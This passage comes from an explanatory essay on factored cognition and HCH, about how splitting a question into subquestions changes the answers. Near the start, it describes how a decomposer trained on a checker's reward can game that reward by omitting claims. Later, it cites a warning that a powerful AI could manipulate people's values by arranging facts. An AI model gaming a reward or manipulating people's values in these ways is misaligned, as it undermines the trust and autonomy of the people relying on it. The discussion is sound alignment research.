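| Reward for giving the correct verdict a high probability | 72.7 | 1.49 | 64.9 | 3.40 |
| Full method | 73.2 | 2.36 | 67.2 | 5.22 |

Rewarding only the checker's results improved performance on the biographies but hurt it on FELM, where the decomposer also wrote fewer subclaims. The full method also did slightly worse on FELM than no training. The FELM test used Google instead of Wikipedia and a different recomposition rule, so unfamiliar topics may not be the only reason for the worse results.

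A split can suit one checker without being a better split. Suppose a checker often rejects true dates because it can't find them in its sources. A decomposer that leaves out dates will get more true sentences accepted, and so a higher reward. But it will also leave out false dates, so the checker will accept sentences it should reject.

The quality criteria wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because they apply to each subclaim separately and a missing subclaim has no score. In a human evaluation, though, the trained model's splits were about as complete as those of other methods, so large omissions don't seem to have been common. The risk is greater if the reward is the checker's confidence, as in Lu and colleagues' learned policy. When Magomere and colleagues tested that policy on long chatbot answers, it identified only 8% of the answers that the evidence did not support.

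They also tested their decomposer with a second checker not used in its training. F1 was higher than with an untrained decomposer in five of six tests, so the benefits of training were not specific to the first checker. In the sixth, on the long chatbot answers, F1 fell from 24.9 to 18.7.

Training can make a decomposer split questions more uniformly, which makes its answers more repeatable. But another team with a different checker might train a decomposer that splits the same questions differently, so the choice of checker would affect the answer.

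### Asking which procedure to use

Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge in Ought's game with a judge and two experts always begin by asking, "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then follows that procedure, so the split depends on an argument about methods rather than on whichever questions the judge happens to think of.

Suppose the experts disagree about whether a critic liked an album. The honest expert proposes reading the final paragraph, where the critic gives an overall verdict. The dishonest one proposes counting positive and negative sentences, because the review is full of ironic praise that would skew the count. A second judge has to decide which procedure is better, and by the same rule starts by asking the experts how to decide. If they disagree again, a third judge faces the same problem.

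The same regress can occur without a dishonest expert. If a node's subquestion is "How should I split this question?", that subquestion may itself be too hard to answer whole, so the next node has to split it.

The regress can end if the experts agree on a procedure, if both procedures give the same verdict, or if a judge can see directly which procedure is better. If judges can settle half of the disputes at each level, only about 3% remain after five levels. But if questions about procedures are no easier than the questions they are meant to settle, adding levels won't help.

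The judge could also test both procedures on reviews with known scores and choose the one that predicts the scores better. This replaces the argument with a measurement, but the open-ended questions that factored cognition is meant for may have no known answers. Without known answers, the tree needs a limit on the number of levels and a default procedure, and whoever chooses the default influences the answer.

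Ought did not report separate results for this strategy.

*Hi-Q* uses a measurement to decide only whether to split a question. It first searches for passages that answer the whole question and splits it only if it finds no answer. On 300 questions, this gave exactly the expected answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the system split every question. This avoids the regress but doesn't settle which split to use.

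### Using disagreement as a warning

When several splits give different answers, the tree can return all of them instead of choosing one. For someone who wants to know how many cells the frog has, "10 to 20 million, depending on the method" is more useful than either number alone.

Agreement is harder to interpret. In the earlier example with a shared false belief on 10% of questions, a single split is right 72% of the time. When two splits agree, their answer is right 81% of the time, and the same is true when three agree. When five agree, it is right only 75% of the time. Independent errors make it rare for five splits to agree, but on questions where the nodes share a false belief, the splits always do. (The example has no easy questions that every split gets right, and such questions would make agreement more reassuring.)

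Running several splits takes much more work than running one, so it would help if a single split could provide a warning. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested something like this on 142,658 online comments. Several people had rated each comment as toxic or not, so the data show which comments they disagreed about. A cheap commercial model estimated the probability that each comment was toxic and answered nine narrower yes-or-no questions about it. Six were about types of toxicity, such as threats, insults and obscenity, and three were about whether the comment was sarcastic, used coded language or targeted a person.

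For each answer with probability p, Yadav calculated the entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the model is certain. The warning signal is the average of this value over a set of subquestions. AUROC measures how good the signal is. It is the probability that a comment from the most disputed quarter gets a higher value than one from the rest, and guessing scores 0.5.

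| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the main question | 0.46 |
| Six questions about types of toxicity | 0.75 |
| Three of those six, averaged over all 20 combinations | 0.72 |
| Questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets | 0.52 |

Even the worst combination of three questions about types of toxicity scored 0.67, so the number of questions doesn't explain why the other three did so badly. The warning therefore depends on the split too, and Yadav concludes that the subquestions have to match the reasons people disagree. The same method had an AUROC of only 0.52 for hate speech on another platform.

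Yadav calls this signal "decomposition-spread", but it measures uncertainty within one set of subquestions, not disagreement between splits. It is at its maximum when the model gives all six subquestions the same probability, 0.5. If the model is almost certain that a comment is an insult and almost certain that it isn't a threat, those answers add almost nothing to the signal, even though they differ.

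The signal was also only about as good as random choice for selecting comments to send to a human moderator because the automatic decision was likely to be a serious mistake. The model's uncertainty about the main question worked better. Even when the signal warns that people would disagree about a question, the tree's answer isn't necessarily wrong.

### How to test a remedy

To find out whether a remedy makes answers less dependent on the split, researchers would need to compare answers from independently written splits with and without it. For voting over three splits, the test could work like this:

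1. Choose 500 questions, including some without a single agreed answer.
2. Have several decomposers write six splits of each question, without seeing any results. Someone else checks their coverage and recomposition rules.
3. Fix every split down to the bottom of the tree, and use the same model, settings, context and budget for every node.
4. Put the six splits into two groups of three. Run each split twice, which gives two separate votes for each group.
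5. Count how often the two groups' votes differ, and subtract how often two votes by the same group differ. The result is the split effect that remains after voting.
6. For comparison, run one split from each group six times, which gives two votes of three runs each, and do the same calculation.

Steps 4 and 6 can share some runs, so this takes 20 runs per question, or 10,000 in total. The studies by Pan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues lack the comparison in step 6. That comparison uses as many runs per vote as voting over three splits, so any difference comes from the variety of splits.

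*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* similarly requires that the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring stay the same when prompts are compared. Several decomposers are necessary because a result for one person's splits may not apply to anyone else's.

For numerical answers, the number of splits and the number of reruns have different effects. Let S be the variance between splits and R the variance between runs of the same split. If the errors are independent, an average over s splits with n runs each has variance

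S/s + R/(s × n)

Suppose S and R are both 1 and there is enough money for 12 runs. Running one split 12 times gives a variance of 1.08, running three splits four times each gives 0.42, and running 12 splits once each gives 0.17. The last option gives the most stable answer, but at least some splits need a second run to distinguish S from R.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured a similar limit in tests of models' coding ability. Depending on the model, 59% to 95% of the variance in scores came from lasting differences between problems, which rerunning cannot reduce.

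Kim and colleagues ran one experiment with much of this control, although it tested only the recomposition step. For 400 questions, they used the same correct subquestions and the same method of answering them, then combined the answers either two at a time or all at once. Combining them two at a time gave exactly the right final answer 98.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for combining them all at once, so at least 27.5% of the final answers must have changed.

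A test also has to measure accuracy wherever the correct answer is known, because a tree that answers "yes" to every question has no rerun noise or split effect.

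## What does this mean for HCH as a definition of considered judgment?

Paul Christiano proposed HCH, the endless tree of copies of one person called Hugh, as a definition of considered judgment, not as a working system. If Hugh's tree reaches opposite verdicts under two different splits, remedies such as voting over several splits therefore don't settle which verdict is his considered judgment.

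Christiano thought HCH was the best available precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also called it "pretty problematic". One alternative is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and understood their own thinking well enough to catch its biases. *Epistemology of HCH* points out that this definition describes a result without saying how to reach it. HCH describes a procedure, but someone still has to show that it leads to the right result.

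The essay suggests checking whether HCH fits our intuitions about enlightened judgments, since there are none to observe and compare it with. Two such intuitions are that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives, not just the most obvious one, and that it shouldn't change without new information. If HCH's answer depends on how the question is split, it may conflict with both, since a different split gives Hugh no new facts about the world.

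### Is anything left undefined?

Christiano described an earlier version of the idea in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, on a website for explaining ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. A person gets a question Q and a few days to answer it. They can use all the normal tools, and also a function J that immediately answers any other question. Let R(Q, J) be the answer they give. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

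J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every question Q

Further thought with J's help never changes J's answers. The definition holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so every answer comes from the same person starting the same few days over with a different question.

Under this definition, Hugh chooses the split himself. Given the same question, instructions, surroundings and budget, he will write the same subquestions. If chance plays a part, there is a fixed distribution over splits, and therefore over answers. The answer depends on the split only because it depends on Hugh, and a definition of his judgment should depend on him. Similarly, someone who thinks about a question for a year may reach a different conclusion depending on which book they read first, but we still call it their considered judgment.

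This argument works only if every chain of subquestions ends. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies the definition if answers can be random, but there may be more than one. Suppose when someone asks Hugh whether it is wrong to eat meat, he puts the same question to J. Let p be the probability that J answers "yes".

| What Hugh does | Chance that Hugh says "yes" | Values of p that satisfy the definition |
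|---|---|---|
| Repeats J's answer | p | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Says the opposite | 1 − p | ½ |
| Asks three times and follows the majority | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, ½ and 1 |

If Hugh repeats the answer, a J that always says "yes" and a J that always says "no" both qualify, and nothing about Hugh favours either. Arbital mentions a similar problem in chess, where someone who doesn't notice that positions can repeat may go round in a loop and give the loop any value.

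A finite budget makes every chain of copies end. In one of Ought's definitions, copies can consult further copies up to a total of n calls, and HCH is the case with no limit. When there is a limit, the lowest copies have to answer without help, and their answers determine every answer above them. But the budget is then part of the definition, and the answer may keep changing however large the budget gets. Suppose the budget limits the number of levels, and Hugh always says the opposite of what his copy says. If he would say "yes" without help, he will say "no" with one level below him, "yes" with two, and so on.

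### Which Hugh?

Once those details are fixed, HCH returns a definite answer or distribution, but some of the details seem to have nothing to do with what Hugh thinks. Suppose he has to judge whether a friend's lie was wrong. His instructions could tell him to begin by listing either the people affected or the relevant principles. Both are sensible, but he might excuse the lie if he starts with the people and condemn it if he starts with the principles. Both versions of HCH are precise, and neither has a better claim to be his considered judgment, so precision alone is not enough to define that judgment.

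*On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, questions whether people have a determinate plan for working out their values that an ideal procedure could carry out. The method someone chooses might depend on the weather, on breakfast, or on the order in which they read certain books. Asking them which choice best represents their plan may not help, because their answer could depend on the same kinds of things. Letting many copies of the person argue doesn't avoid the problem, since something still has to determine the rules of the argument.

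HCH may even make this worse, because all the copies start in the same state. Suppose Hugh would condemn the lie on 60% of days and excuse it on the rest. If 101 Hughs from different days voted, they would condemn it about 98% of the time, and two such votes would disagree only about 4% of the time. If all 101 copies came from the same day, they would vote unanimously, and trees from two different days would disagree 48% of the time.

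Christiano could have defined HCH with a Hugh from a different day at each node. That would average out his moods, but not his lasting habits or the effect of instructions that every copy receives.

### Can a large tree try many splits?

Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, argues that a careful Hugh wouldn't immediately split a hard question, because one bad split at the top could ruin everything below it. Hugh could pass the question unchanged to something like a scientific community inside the tree. Some teams would try different approaches, while others would criticise and summarise the work and judge which approaches were promising. Copies of Hugh could also ask about anything ambiguous and trace a subquestion back to the question it came from. HCH doesn't have to be efficient, so it could spend more than 99% of its time making the answer robust.

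A large tree has plenty of time for this. If each human has one day and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains 1.1 billion days of thought, which is about 3 million years, and 1% of that is about 30,000 years.

In such a tree, the exact wording of the instructions should matter less. A Hugh whose instructions begin with principles would still have teams that begin with the people affected. If both approaches survived criticism and still led to different answers, the tree could report the disagreement. Collman sees no strong reason to expect a wrong answer when the tree could instead admit its limits and make some useful suggestions, though he doesn't claim that HCH could solve every problem.

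This depends on Hugh being capable enough to organise the work. Arbital compares adults with a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. The child wouldn't think to ask, "How should I approach this question?" Christiano thinks there is a good chance that adults are past the threshold for using such a tree well. If so, small differences between careful people might matter little, because each would think to try the others' splits. But they would also have to correct errors faster than their corrections introduce new ones.

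John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies that Hugh can't delegate all of this. If he lacks the background to distinguish real expertise from a convincing imitation, he probably can't tell which of his copies have that background either. He won't learn what the tree has missed by watching it work unless he already knows what to look for. Even the question at the top may not express what Hugh wants to know, and every team will start from that wording.

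Wentworth also wants a list of everything the humans must do for HCH to work, so people can judge the whole plan. Collman answers that such a list can't be complete, because if we could write down everything Hugh needs to do, we wouldn't need Hugh. He expects a carefully chosen team with good tools to notice most of what matters, but admits that this is only an expectation.

Trying more splits can also do harm. Wentworth worries that the messages that travel furthest up a tree will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. Suppose one argument in a thousand is wrong but irresistible. If Hugh reads 100 arguments, he has about a 10% chance of meeting one, but if he reads 10,000, he almost certainly will. Trees with very different splits might reach the same answer because the same bad argument convinced Hugh in each of them.

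### Deciding the splits in advance

Another way to limit the effect of Hugh's habits is for a team to plan how the nodes will split questions. William Saunders describes three versions of HCH:

- *Mechanical Turk.* Bob, a worker hired online, splits each question as he thinks best.
- *Lookup table.* Alice's team of safety researchers writes down 100 million possible questions. For each one, they list the subquestions and write simple code to combine the answers.
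- *Overseer's manual.* Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies it and follows it. The manual replaces a table that would be too long to write, much as learning German replaces a list of translations of every possible ten-word sentence.

Saunders argues that the first version doesn't adequately explain why HCH would be safe, and that the design work in the other two might. That work could also help with choosing a split, because Alice's team could test many splits before anyone relied on them and avoid those where a trivial rewording changes the verdict.

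But planning doesn't ensure only one good choice. If the team found two equally good splits for 20 of the 100 million questions, there would be more than a million equally good tables. Planning also makes it less clear whose judgment the tree represents. Bob does the work, but Alice's team decides which considerations he looks at. This may be acceptable in a system for answering questions safely, but it's a strange definition of Bob's considered judgment.

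Wei Dai responded that the lookup table gives up one reason people had been optimistic about Christiano's approach, which was that a system that learns to reason in ways humans endorse might cope with problems nobody foresaw. A table works only if researchers find and solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build it. The same is true of Bob to the extent that he merely applies the manual.

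Saunders partly agreed. He noted that a human with a manual can still understand a question with a typo, and that a team could add a thousand extra questions to catch mistakes. But the team would still need ways to correct anything that might go wrong in the reasoning. Giving Bob more freedom to deal with surprises also lets his own habits determine more of the split.

### Does understanding come apart in this way?

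Steven Byrnes doubts that people's understanding divides into pieces that can work separately. He compares it to a huge number of small routines, each triggered by situations where it is relevant. A programmer can rely on the imperfect rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, because seeing a file path brings an exception to mind. A node in factored cognition is like someone who presents a report at a meeting and then leaves, and so can't add anything important that a later remark would have brought to mind.

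If Byrnes is right, the split determines which of Hugh's knowledge gets used. Two trees of identical Hughs could show him different combinations of facts and so bring different exceptions to mind. Adding copies helps only if one of them sees the right facts together. Byrnes saw something similar on engineering teams, where the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm. Team members needed heavily overlapping knowledge to notice this. He still thinks factored cognition might work.

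Wentworth's doubts come from his work in and around bureaucracies. He argues that people are bad at finding clean ways to divide problems unless someone has already found them, as on a production line. (As the debate research showed, a good split can exist without anyone being able to find it.)

Wei Dai isn't convinced that bureaucracies are a good guide to HCH. In economic theory, many inefficiencies in organisations come from people having different interests, whereas copies of Hugh all want the same thing. Wentworth replies that the startups where he worked, with about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, had plenty of coordination problems.

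This dispute is mainly about whether HCH would be capable, but it also matters for whether its answers are determinate. If good splits are hard to find, Hugh will often have to use a poor one, and there are usually many poor splits.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

On a question of fact, different splits can converge on the truth. Arbital's example is whether White can win from a given chess position. Hugh can consider each possible move and ask J whether White wins after it. If J's answers are correct, so is Hugh's, and any other valid split will lead to the same result.

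When two trees give different answers to a factual question, Hugh may not be able to tell which is wrong. If he doesn't know how much Mars weighs and can't find out, different splits will lead him to different guesses. But they differ because he lacks information, and a measurement could settle the question.

Unlike questions about chess, questions of value may have no answer that is correct independently of the procedure used to reach it. On the view that Carlsmith examines, something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it. The output of the idealizing procedure is then correct because the procedure produced it, and if two equally good procedures disagree, neither output is mistaken. Someone who believes in moral facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes can reject this view and treat moral questions more like chess, but would still need some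 way to tell which tree's answer was correct.

Stuart Armstrong argues that people's values are underdefined. One of his examples is a survey from around 1950 that asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States and whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. The table shows how many said yes.

| Order of the questions | Communist journalists | American journalists |
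|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

At least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist journalists differently if the questions had come in the other order, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what these people's true values were. Some probably had firm views, but most had a mild attachment to both press freedom and their country, and the first question brought one of these to mind. Expertise may not prevent this, since professional philosophers' judgments about moral dilemmas also depend on the order in which they read the cases.

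(The measure of split effect used for other experiments would give only 14 percentage points here. It compares two randomly chosen people, who often disagree even when they get the questions in the same order. HCH concerns a single person, so what matters is whether that person's answer would flip.)

Nodes in HCH don't see one another's questions, so this exact effect wouldn't occur between them, but a split could produce a similar one. To decide about communist journalists, Hugh might ask whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union, and whether the same rule should apply to both countries. Or he might ask whether communist journalists could endanger national security, and whether press freedom is worth that danger. As in the choice between two disease programmes, he could answer sincerely with either split and reach opposite conclusions.

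Some of this disagreement may be factual. For example, Hugh could investigate how often foreign journalists pass on secrets. Once the trees agree on the facts, the remaining disagreement is over how much fairness should count against security. More thought might reconcile the two, or it might just strengthen whichever principle Hugh started with.

Armstrong argues that there will be several safe ways to resolve such conflicts, and that choosing one is itself a value judgment. For instance, people behave differently when drunk, and someone, probably sober, has to decide whether the drunk behavior reveals their true values. He also warns that if people's values depend on accidental facts, a powerful AI could change the values by arranging the facts. Whoever writes Hugh's instructions in HCH has a little of this power.

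### What would count as a determinate answer?

A test could start with a list of changes that Hugh agrees in advance should make no difference to his judgment, such as rewording the instructions or starting on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Let V be the set of versions of HCH with these changes, and A(q, v, n) the answer that version v gives to question q with budget n. HCH has a determinate answer a if there is some budget N such that

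P(A(q, v, n) = a) ≥ 0.95 for every v in V and every n ≥ N

The 95% threshold is arbitrary. A tree that returns "yes" 60% of the time fails the test even if every version returns "yes" at that same rate, because the test requires a definite answer and not just a consistent distribution over answers. The condition on n rules out answers that keep changing as the tree grows. Nobody can build HCH, so one could only run small trees with increasing budgets and see whether the answers seemed to settle.

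The result depends on which changes V includes. Almost every question will pass if V includes only a change of font in the instructions, but few questions of value will pass if it includes changes that would turn Hugh into a different person. Hugh's opinion about which changes matter is a reasonable starting point, but it may also depend on how someone asks him.

Carlsmith shows why a better procedure can't easily avoid this. Requiring that people endorse the procedure after going through it is too weak, since someone who has been brainwashed may endorse the brainwashing. Adding more checks has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of Hugh think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? Someone has to choose a limit that the procedure itself doesn't justify.

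Even when separate questions each have a determinate answer, those answers can conflict. *Epistemology of HCH* discusses Abram Demski's comparison of HCH with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to logical claims with guarantees of rationality. There is no reason to expect HCH to have these guarantees by default. It might gain some of them if the humans eventually noticed and corrected any inconsistency that an efficient program could exploit by betting against them.

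### When "it depends" is a good answer

If Hugh's values don't settle a question, a confident "yes" would misrepresent him. In the journalists example, the tree could output, "Yes if equal treatment matters more to you than security, and no otherwise." The different versions of HCH might all give this answer, even though their answers would differ if limited to "yes" or "no". The conditional answer would then be Hugh's considered judgment, and it would pass the test.

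But the answer has to say what it depends on, because a tree that replied "it depends" to every question would pass the test perfectly and be useless. Each part of a conditional answer should also pass the test separately. For example, if Hugh has decided that equal treatment matters more, the versions should agree that the answer is "yes". If the question is factual and unambiguous, the tree should give a probability instead, because the truth doesn't depend on Hugh's method.

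Christiano originally wanted a machine that would ask J "What should I do?" and then do it, and such a machine can't act on "it depends". Sometimes it could look for an option that every version of Hugh accepts. If some versions would admit all the journalists and others none, they might all accept admitting a few for a trial year. Carlsmith makes the related point that a person's idealized selves may disagree about a lot and still have much in common, and that the person might reasonably prefer any of their choices to one made without further reflection.

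If there is no option that all the versions accept, the machine could ask the real Hugh to choose. But he would be making a new decision, and HCH would not have shown that he already held that view.
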